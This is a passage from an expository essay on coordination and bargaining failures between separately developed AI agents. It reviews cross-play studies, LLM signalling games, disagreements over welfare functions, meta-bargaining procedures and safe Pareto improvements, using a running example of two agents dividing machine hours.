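The same models might fail to agree if each had to make a single claim without talking. Suppose agent A uses Qwen3-Max as the buyer and agent B uses GPT-5.2 as the seller. Each claims the share of the 100 hours that its model gets in that role when negotiating with itself. A claims 91 hours and B claims 62, or 153 in total, so both get the fallback. When these two models actually negotiated, the buyer got 59 per cent on average and the seller 41.

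## Learning agents trained separately and then paired

The claims of 91 and 62 hours come from models that each reach agreement when they negotiate with themselves. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have measured this kind of failure directly by training agents in separate runs and then pairing them. An agent's self-play score is its results with the partner from its own run, and its cross-play score is its results with partners from other runs.

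Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. Two agents trained together learn to pull the same 1-point lever, but chance determines which of the nine. Agents from different runs therefore match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average, although every run ended with a perfect self-play score. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that no agent is at fault in such cases and no run has failed, so the average self-play score across runs does not reveal the problem.

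Cross-play can fail for at least three reasons. The developers may have trained their agents on different models of the game, for example with different fallbacks. They may have used the same model but different rules for choosing among its equilibria. Or they may have used the same model and rule, but the rule left a tie that each training run broke at random, as with the nine levers.

### Training agents to ignore labels

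The 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers can both identify without shared names. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, leads agents to it. In each training game, each of the two copies sees the levers under its own random renaming. A copy that always pulls "lever 3" then matches its partner only by chance, while the 0.9 lever stays recognisable under any renaming. The agents learn to pull it and score 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play. Formally, Other-Play looks for the pair of strategies (π₁, π₂) with the highest average value of

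J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the score and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs of the game unchanged.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. Renaming the colours does not change the game, so Other-Play shuffled the colour names separately for each player. For each training method, the researchers trained 12 agents that differed in their networks and random seeds:

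| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task (predicting which cards are playable) | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so they give no hint of which agents will work with a stranger.

An agent with a good cross-play score may still play poorly with people. One older self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but 9.15 with twenty members of a board game club. The same people averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that training agents with more varied partners often does not prepare them reliably for unfamiliar ones either.

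Other-Play seems to tolerate differences in programming. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 22 versions of it that differed in technical details and kept the 11 that played well with themselves. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. But one team wrote all the versions and tested them in a single game.

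Agents trained separately can still be compatible. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate training runs did almost as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own. This may be because roads and lanes already settle many of the questions that two drivers would otherwise need a convention for.

### Ties that remain without labels

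One of the Hanabi agents trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play does not remove this convention, because renaming the colours leaves it unchanged, so another run can learn a different one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a flaw in the method itself, using a small game that can be restated for the machine.

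Suppose agents A and B each choose one of two maintenance slots on Monday and again on Tuesday. Each match scores 1 and each mismatch −1, and after Monday each agent sees what the other chose. Their developers may use different names for the slots, so on Monday the agents can only choose at random. If they match, they can match again on Tuesday by both repeating Monday's choice or both switching. If they do not match, they choose at random again.

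Both plans score 0.5 on average, all from Tuesdays that follow a match, so Other-Play ranks them equally. But if A learned to repeat and B learned to switch, every match on Monday leads to a mismatch on Tuesday, and the average falls to −0.5. If each agent is equally likely to learn either plan, separately trained agents average zero, which is no better than choosing at random on both days.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory has no such tie, because it solves Tuesday's game as if Monday had not happened. So the agents choose at random on Tuesday too and also average zero. Treutlein and colleagues note more generally that applying label symmetries in Harsanyi and Selten's standard form leaves agents too little room to coordinate.

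Treutlein and colleagues proposed that all developers use the same function to score candidate plans. Each developer trains several agents and keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers proved that this is the best possible method when developers can agree on an algorithm but not on labels. With up to 32 candidates per developer, it came close to the best achievable cross-play score.

They still considered it unsatisfactory. Their function was a neural network with random weights, so agreeing on it amounts to agreeing on an arbitrary convention, which they were trying to avoid. They suggested that developers should share only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or code. "Repeat what worked" might qualify as such an idea, but they conceded that the boundary is vague.

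### Conventions that each model considers natural

Language models can play a game they weren't trained on from a written description, but they also break ties in incompatible ways. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal.

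Alice and Bob earn 10 points if both take "light on" to mean cat, but the opposite code works just as well. If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability q, using the light earns 20q − 10 points on average. This beats the certain 5 points from removing the wall only if q is above 3/4, so Alice should remove the wall when they have no agreed code.

Most of the models did not choose the wall, though two smaller ones, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did. Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" for cat, so it did well when paired with itself. GPT-5.2, in Bob's position, took the same signal to mean dog. In its reasoning, each model described its choice as the usual or natural one, and mixed pairs generally scored well below 5 points. Greater capability or longer reasoning did not reliably help.

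GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of games, but in only about 5 per cent when the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy. In the other games with that prompt, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. A model with a stable idea of the natural code should do better when told that its partner is an identical copy.

Hayler and colleagues then added to both agents' prompts a short written principle that ruled out any signal the players could replace with an equivalent one. The agents then consistently removed the wall. But in other games the principle made them too cautious, and they took the safe option when they could have built up a convention as they played.

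Both players had the same description and the same payoffs, so different models of the game cannot explain these failures. Hayler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the failures came from poor reasoning about the partner or from not noticing that no convention exists.

### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

In all of these games the partners share one score, so neither prefers one convention to another. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose interests conflict. It describes rules for choosing an agreement as welfare functions, which combine the parties' payoffs into one number to maximise. Normative disagreement occurs when developers train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

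When a negotiation looks the same from both sides, reasonable welfare functions agree. If the options are 60/40 and 40/60 and both agents can see the same coin toss, every impartial function recommends the toss. In an asymmetric problem they can disagree. Here is one of the paper's examples in machine time, where the agents can choose 80/20 or 40/40 and get nothing if they choose differently:

| Welfare function | 80/20 | 40/40 | Shared coin toss | Selects |
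|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (total hours) | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80/20 |
| Egalitarian (smaller share) | 20 | 40 | 30 | 40/40 |
| Nash (product) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,800 | Coin toss |

Some equilibria would not be selected by any impartial welfare function, such as one that gives the two agents 1 and 11 points when another would give them 15 and 10.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games that last many rounds. A repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players lose points if the other takes a coin of their colour, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two games are asymmetric. One repeats the choice between 80/20 and 40/40. The other is a version of the Coin Game in which the players can collect some coins only together, and these shared coins give one player more points. Always collecting the shared coins gives the largest total, but a rule that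 also takes equality into account lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin that only that player can collect.

One of the two training methods takes a welfare function as an input. The agent learns a joint plan that maximises this function, then follows its own part of the plan and punishes a partner that seems to defect. Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions, the total payoff and the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

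Separately trained agents cooperated well in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the asymmetric games, cooperation fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. These are the scores in the asymmetric Coin Game, where 1 means that play was optimal under at least one of the two functions and 0 means that cooperation broke down. The rows give the function of the player in one role and the columns that of the player in the other:

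| | Total | Total with inequality penalty | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total with inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different functions scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 when the roles were swapped. A likely reason is that each agent's function favours that agent in the first case and its partner in the second, so in the second case neither demands something the other resists. Different ideas of fairness therefore prevented cooperation only when each favoured the agent using it, which is probably the usual case when developers choose for themselves.

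The agents trained on the same correct model of the game, including each other's rewards, so these results isolate the effect of different selection rules. The researchers discarded runs of the 80/20 game in which an agent trained to maximise the total had learned the 40/40 outcome. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out how often training fails to produce the intended rule.

The second training method, LOLA, does not use a welfare function. Each agent accounts for how its own changes affect what the other learns. Separate runs in the 80/20 game still ended at different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs failed when paired. These failures look more like ties broken by chance than disagreement over fairness.

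### The price of flexibility

Stastny and colleagues then tested policies they call norm-adaptive, in which an agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from its set and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that no function in the set explains. In the table above, the score of 0.12 rose to 0.69 when one of the two agents accepted both functions and to 0.91 when the other did. In the 80/20 game, coordination failed only when the two sets had no function in common.

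A flexible agent tends to end up with its partner's preferred rule. Suppose A's developer prefers 80/20 and B's prefers 40/40, and two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either. Leaving out the rounds they lose while adjusting, the developers expect these hours for A and B:

| | B insists on 40/40 | B accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on 80/20 | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| A accepts either | 40, 40 | 60, 30 |

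Each developer wants its agent to insist if the other agent is flexible, and to be flexible if the other agent insists. Choosing how flexible to make their agents is therefore another bargaining problem for the developers.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. Suppose the 80/20 plan and the 40/40 plan are both equilibria, and A follows its part of the first while B follows its part of the second. A then gets at most 40 hours, because if it could get more against B's part of the 40/40 plan, that plan would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, B gets at most 20 hours. An agent that exceeds this limit against partners with other rules must be using a strategy that some partner can exploit.

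### Later work on games with conflicting interests

The 2021 experiments used small games and simple networks, and much of the later work on unfamiliar partners has studied only games with shared rewards. The studies in which players' interests conflict support the warning about flexibility. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) paired different types of agent in a game with two equilibria, each better for one player. Agents that followed a best-response policy got their preferred equilibrium against every learning agent, because missing out on rewards did not make them change, while the learners adapted.

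*ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent to detect whether its partner can adapt. If so, the agent keeps signalling a better convention instead of conforming at once. The agent did as well as those trained with other methods when its partner was inflexible, and better when its partner was adaptive. Holding out helps both partners in a game with shared rewards, but when agents are dividing machine time, the same skill could let one hold out for its own preferred share.

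Tests with language models are less encouraging about unfamiliar partners. In the contest reported in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), some agents did well in particular scenarios, but few did well across scenarios. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to cooperate selectively, including in a game about splitting items. The model cooperated with itself and resisted defectors, but in that comparison each trained agent met only partners with the same random seed, so this cooperation is close to a self-play result.

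### Selection rules that come with the training method

A developer can also adopt a selection rule without meaning to. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, agents that learn independently while trying random actions usually converge to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Several techniques, such as starting with optimistic estimates of each action's value, push them towards the payoff-dominant one instead. The paper therefore classes these techniques as equilibrium selection devices, although their inventors presented them as improvements to learning. If only one of two developers uses such a technique successfully, the two developers' agents will choose differently in the stag hunt.

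Language models can differ in how they select an agreement. In another game by Hayler and colleagues, the agents could both pull the lever that paid slightly more than the others, 1.01 points, or both pull one marked with a big red arrow. The models wrote programs to play the game. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the higher payoff, though either rule would have worked if both agents had used it.

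### Agents that learned different games

None of these experiments cleanly isolates the effect of modelling the game differently. Hu and colleagues, Wolski and colleagues, and Stastny and colleagues each trained all the agents they paired in the same simulated game. A high cross-play score therefore does not show what would happen if each developer had built its own simulator. Treutlein and colleagues let each developer have a separate version of the game, but these versions differ only in what things are called.

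Hayler and colleagues rewrote the game with the cat and the dog while keeping its payoffs. When they changed "light on" and "light off" to a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, and the two small models that had played well removed it less often. Translating the description into German also changed what some models did. The models' programs often matched animals to signals in alphabetical order. Cat comes before dog in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German, so two agents with the same rule could end up with opposite codes if their descriptions were in different languages.

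*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) tested language models that did not know the payoffs, which were also random. With each of the three methods it compared, the models did well at settling on some equilibrium by the end of 200 rounds, though results varied between games. They had more difficulty following the particular cooperative plan named in the prompt. In a game with two equilibria that favour different players, models using the best method, PS-BR, followed that plan 78.6 per cent of the time near the end, while the unmodified models never did. Repeated play can therefore make up for not knowing the payoffs, but two agents that negotiate only once do not have that opportunity to learn.

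A cleaner test would train two agents with the same method, welfare function and tie-break, but different simulators. Suppose both agents maximise the Nash product, but only A's simulator includes the 36 hours that A can get on a second machine. If training works as intended, A claims 68 hours and B claims 50, and the failure comes entirely from the difference between their simulators. Switching between welfare functions would not help, because the agents already use the same one. Stastny and colleagues leave to future work disagreements over beliefs and models of the world, including the prior selection problem.

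## Agreeing on a shared model before bargaining

Agents whose models differ, as when only A's simulator includes the 36 hours on the second machine, could exchange messages and try to settle on one before they bargain. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes that each agent report its private model, that the two combine their reports into one game, and that both play its solution. Here, they could average A's fallback, which is 36 hours in one model and zero in the other, to get 18. Nash's formula then gives A 59 hours and B 41, so the claims add up to 100.

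### Averaging two estimates

Clifton's example is a noisy version of Chicken. Applied to the machine's hours, the example lets each agent claim either 75 or 25. If both claim 75, they get nothing, and if both claim 25, half the hours go unused. Both developers have told their agents to play the equilibrium with the larger total payoff. The 75/25 and 25/75 divisions are equally good in total, but each agent makes its own estimate, ε, of how much better the first is, with some random error.

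An agent that sees a positive ε claims its share of a 75/25 split, and one that sees a negative ε claims its share of a 25/75 split. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, A sees a positive number and B a negative one a quarter of the time. Both then claim 75 hours and get nothing. In another quarter of cases, both claim 25. The claims add up to 100 only half the time, and each agent gets 31.25 hours on average.

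If both agents instead report their estimates and use the average, they always select the same division, and each expects 50 hours.

### Why agents must sometimes refuse

Each agent can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If A adds σ to its estimate and B reports honestly, the average is positive 76 per cent of the time instead of half the time. A then expects 63 hours and B 37.

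In Clifton's remedy, each agent refuses a report that is too far from its own, since a large gap is evidence of lying. After a refusal, both agents make the claims they would have made without talking. Suppose A sees ε = 1, B sees −3, and they accept reports up to 5 apart. If both are honest, the average is −1 and A gets 25 hours. If A reports 4 instead, the average would be 0.5 and A would get 75 hours, but the reports are 7 apart, so B refuses, both claim 75, and A gets nothing. A does not know B's estimate when it reports, so it has to weigh the chance of a better division against the chance of a refusal.

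The same rule also catches honest agents whose estimates happen to differ widely. With normal errors, these are the refusal rates for different cutoffs:

| Largest gap accepted | Both report honestly | A exaggerates by σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 15.7% | 25.7% |
| 3σ | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| 4σ | 0.5% | 1.7% |

A stricter cutoff discourages lying more but also rejects more honest reports. Clifton concludes that agents will sometimes fail to agree on a model even in equilibrium. When honest agents refuse each other, their estimates usually have opposite signs, so refusals tend to happen when the original claims are incompatible.

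He also simulated two developers who each chose whether their agent would exaggerate by 0, σ/3, 2σ/3 or σ. He averaged the payoffs over 1,000 games and found a single Nash equilibrium in the developers' choices. The agents accepted reports up to 8σ apart, a cutoff he found by trial and expects real training to optimise.

That cutoff is very loose. If σ is the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, two agents that both exaggerate by σ would refuse each other only about once in 90,000 games. Exaggeration then adds almost no risk of refusal, so each developer should choose the largest amount available. The two exaggerations cancel out in the average, and the agents still match. The simulation therefore illustrates the value of a common model better than it tests whether refusals deter exaggeration.

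### What the agents must already share

To use this method outside a toy example, a developer would train an agent with four components: a policy for reporting its model, a set of acceptable ways to combine models, a policy for accepting or refusing a report, and a set of acceptable solution rules. Accepting several rules resembles the norm-adaptive policies that Stastny and colleagues tested. If the developer trains the agent to imitate people, those people would have to specify the models. Clifton considers this a major practical challenge because the models could be extremely complicated. He suggests that developers might address it by extracting a model from a neural network they have already trained.

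Averaging also works only when the models differ in a number. If A treats the 36 hours as a disagreement payoff and B treats them as an outside option, they already agree on the number, so averaging can't resolve the difference. If only one model lists the priority setting, the agents first have to decide whether to include it. They also need to use the same units, because averaging 36 hours and 2,160 minutes without converting them gives a meaningless number.

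Clifton himself raises objections to agreeing on a shared model. The agreed model might be one in which conflict happens in equilibrium, for instance because the parties hide their strength. A shared mistake is also dangerous. For example, two states that both underestimate the chance of a false alarm might put nuclear weapons on sensitive triggers.

Clifton considers it a safety risk to train agents to write down a utility function and maximise it in negotiations, because they might come to make other decisions in the same way. Developers also still face a game with many equilibria when they choose how their agents report and combine models. The agents would need a shared prior, which in Clifton's formal version comes from training both on the same distribution of environments. They would also have to learn the procedure before they met, and Clifton leaves open how far developers would coordinate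 on teaching it.

### Bargaining over the rule

Suppose the agents already share a model, in which B may receive at most 40 of the 100 hours, but they favour different rules. A proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives A 71.4 hours, and B proposes Nash's formula, which gives B 40. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, studied a procedure for such disputes. After each round, the agents rule out every agreement that gives either of them more than it has just claimed, and apply their rules again to what is left:

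| Round | A's claim (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | B's claim (Nash) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4 | 40 | 111.4 |
| 2 | 64.1 | 40 | 104.1 |
| 3 | 61.6 | 40 | 101.6 |
| 4 | 60.6 | 40 | 100.6 |

A's claim approaches 60, its share under Nash's division. B never has to lower its claim, because 60/40 remains possible as long as A claims at least 60, and by the independence axiom Nash's formula then selects it again. A's claim falls because A's rule depends on the best deal A could hope for, which gets worse each round.

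Whatever rule A proposes, it therefore cannot get more than 60 hours against an opponent that uses Nash's formula. If both agents proposed the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B would get only 28.6 hours and would gain by switching to Nash's formula. Van Damme proved that Nash's is the only rule that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) notes that an older scheme of step-by-step concessions, which Frederik Zeuthen and later Harsanyi studied, also leads to Nash's solution.

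Van Damme's result applies to rules that are efficient, symmetric, independent of utility scales and sensitive to risk. Sensitivity to risk means that a party does not lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a related procedure that allows every rule and leads to the same conclusion for any number of parties.

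Both agents must also start from the same feasible set and disagreement point. Suppose both use Nash's formula, but only A knows about the cap of 40 hours. A claims 60 and B claims 50. When they rule out agreements that exceed these claims, the best division is still 60/40 in A's model and 50/50 in B's, so they repeat the same claims forever. The stability that makes Nash's formula win when the agents share a model prevents them from correcting a difference between their models.

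Two agents using the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would do better here. A would start by claiming 71.4 hours and B 50. As they responded to each other's claims, B's claim would fall below the cap it did not know about, and by the fourth round they would agree on about 61.2 hours for A and 38.8 for B. This works only because they can see each other's claims and neither switches rules to hold out for a better deal.

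### The choice of procedure

Other procedures for resolving a clash between rules lead to other agreements. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) keeps the feasible set fixed and improves the disagreement point at each stage until it reaches an efficient agreement. For the machine, one could guarantee each agent the smaller of the two shares the rules propose for it. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Nash's formula, these shares are 60 hours for A and 28.6 for B. Both rules would then divide the remaining 11.4 hours equally, giving A 65.7 hours and B 34.3. A would prefer this procedure and B would prefer van Damme's.

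Van Damme's procedure can also leave hours unused. If A proposes Nash's formula and B proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A claims 60 hours and B claims 28.6. The claims total less than the 100 hours available, so the agents stop there and 11.4 hours go unused. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, showed that the procedure is not always efficient and proposed an efficient version that keeps van Damme's conclusions.

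Naeve-Steinweg's earlier paper, *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997), modified a procedure by Youngsub Chun so that the equal-gains rule, instead of Nash's, is the only one that is always an equilibrium choice. This makes it even harder to use a procedure to settle which rule is best, because a developer who wants a particular rule to be chosen can argue for the procedure that favours it. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) adds another procedure, based on concessions.

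The agents would need a further procedure to choose among these, and then another to choose that procedure. The sequence ends only if the developers agree on something in advance or if one procedure stands out to both of them. Van Damme's proof may make his procedure stand out, but a developer whose agent would get fewer hours under it has a reason to prefer a different one.

### Bargaining over categories

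Agents can also disagree about what the words in a deal mean. Suppose they agree to share the machine's peak hours equally, but A's developer counts 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. as peak and B's developer counts noon to 10 p.m. Game theorists have modelled such disputes as a game in which two agents with different categories bargain over a common set.

If the disagreement is focused, the game is zero-sum. For example, if the developers differed only about the hours from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m., every hour that the agents classified A's way would be a loss to B. If the disagreement is more widespread, the agents' interests are no longer purely opposed, but the only equilibrium is strange because they reclassify some things that both had classified alike. In the machine example, they would call some hours between noon and 6 p.m. off-peak, although both developers had called them peak.

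Both agents dislike such a change and do better under a cooperative solution that avoids it. An agreed vocabulary can therefore be worse than necessary, even though both agents bargained sensibly over it. The model also assumes that the agents can recognise the same things before they have agreed what to call them. That is easy for hours on a calendar, but harder for something like an "urgent job".

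### Making failure less costly

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which do not require the agents to expect the same equilibrium. A safe Pareto improvement replaces a game with another that should be at least as good for every player, however they would have played the original. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so both players ignore the option to concede.

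Before playing, the two make binding commitments. They will first name "dare" or "swerve" in a game of words, and then act in the real game according to a fixed table:

| Words named by players 1 and 2 | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
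| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This changes only the zero and unit of each player's utility, so the players should name the words for the actions they would have chosen in the original game. No player loses in any row.

An agreement to toss a coin over who dares would instead give each player an expected payoff of 3. If each is confident that the other will swerve, both would refuse it, because each expects 5 without it. They would accept the table, because each still expects 5 under it. The players could then select incompatible equilibria, but if both dare, the commitments raise their payoffs from −9 to −2.

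Making only the crash less harmful might lead the players to crash more often. In the original game, a player should dare if it thinks the other is less than 1/6 likely to dare. If the crash payoff were −2 instead of −9 and nothing else changed, that threshold would rise to 2/5. Under the full table, the threshold is still 1/6.

This method cannot help A and B when each must name either 75/25 or 25/75. Both divisions already use all 100 hours, so any change that hurts neither agent must leave the payoffs from both divisions as they are. Each agent's new payoff must also be a multiple of the old one plus a constant. The only such rule that keeps 75 and 25 the same also keeps zero the same, so the agents still get nothing when they name different divisions.

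Sauerberg and Oesterheld get round this limit by bringing in an outsider. Applied to the machine, their approach would let the agents sell the outsider the right to use it whenever they name different divisions. In the equilibrium where each asks for the larger share three times in four, this happens 5/8 of the time, so the right is worth 62.5 hours on average. If they sell it for that price and split the proceeds equally, each expects 18.75 hours from using the machine and 31.25 from the sale, or 50 in total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such schemes exist under very mild conditions, essentially whenever outcomes differ in total payoff. However, the price depends on what the outsider believes, and an outsider should be wary of buying from agents who may know that they will match.

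### The assumptions behind safe improvements

In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) assume that removing a strictly dominated strategy doesn't change how players play a game. They also assume that players play two games alike if the games differ only in names and in the zero and unit of each player's utility. Under these assumptions, someone choosing between games for others to play can sometimes show that one is better for everyone without predicting the outcome of either. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses the same kind of correspondence between games to study commitments that others can verify after the game.

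These assumptions are weaker than a full theory of selection, but Harsanyi and Selten's theory violates the first one. In the earlier game with options X, Y and Z, deleting the useless option X lowers each agent's payoff under their theory from about 10 hours to about one. The two assumptions imply that playing the game without X, with two hours added to every payoff, is a safe improvement. Agents that use Harsanyi and Selten's theory would accept this change if offered it, and would get about three hours each instead of about ten.

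The second assumption is doubtful for language models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that changing only the unit of payoff affected how often they cooperated. If two models would swerve in the original Chicken game but dare in the new one, they would get −2 each instead of 3. Developers could test whether their own agents play both games the same way before relying on the commitments.

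Clifton noted in 2021 that safe Pareto improvements also seem to require the players to share an explicit model of the game. In the table above, player 1 gets 5 in both games if it dares and player 2 swerves. If player 1's model instead puts that payoff at 5.2 in the original game, the new game is no longer safe for it.

A table whose payoffs are three quarters of the old ones plus 1.5 leaves more room for error. A successful dare gives the daring player 5.25 and the other player 2.25. A player who valued the original outcome at 5.2 would still accept this table, but a crash now means a loss of 5.25 instead of 2.

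### Choosing among safe improvements

Choosing between the two tables raises a milder version of the selection problem. A player confident that the other will swerve prefers the second table, which gives it 5.25 instead of 5, while a player worried about a crash prefers the first. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient algorithms for finding the best safe improvement, but the players must first agree on what counts as best. In the scheme with the outsider, A and B would likewise have to agree on how to split the 62.5 hours.

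In a related proposal, the agents choose the improvement after a failure. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each player submits a program that can respond to the other's. Each program contains a default strategy and a renegotiation function, which replaces an inefficient result with one better for both players. The players get the replacement if both functions return the same one; otherwise, the default result stands.

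Suppose A and B each claim 75 of 100 hours, so both would get nothing. If both functions replace this outcome with a 50/50 split, each gets 50 hours. If A's function returns 60/40 and B's returns 50/50, they still get nothing. So if the developers disagree about what is fair, the second attempt fails like the first because the two proposals are incompatible.

If their claims stay the same, the agents are never worse off for having tried. But developers might change the claims once they expect renegotiation. Without renegotiation, an agent choosing between claiming 75 and 25 hours should claim 75 only if it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to do the same. If it expects to get 50 hours whenever both claim 75, it should always claim 75. If the two functions then turn out to differ, the agents lose the agreements they would have reached when one of them accepted 25.
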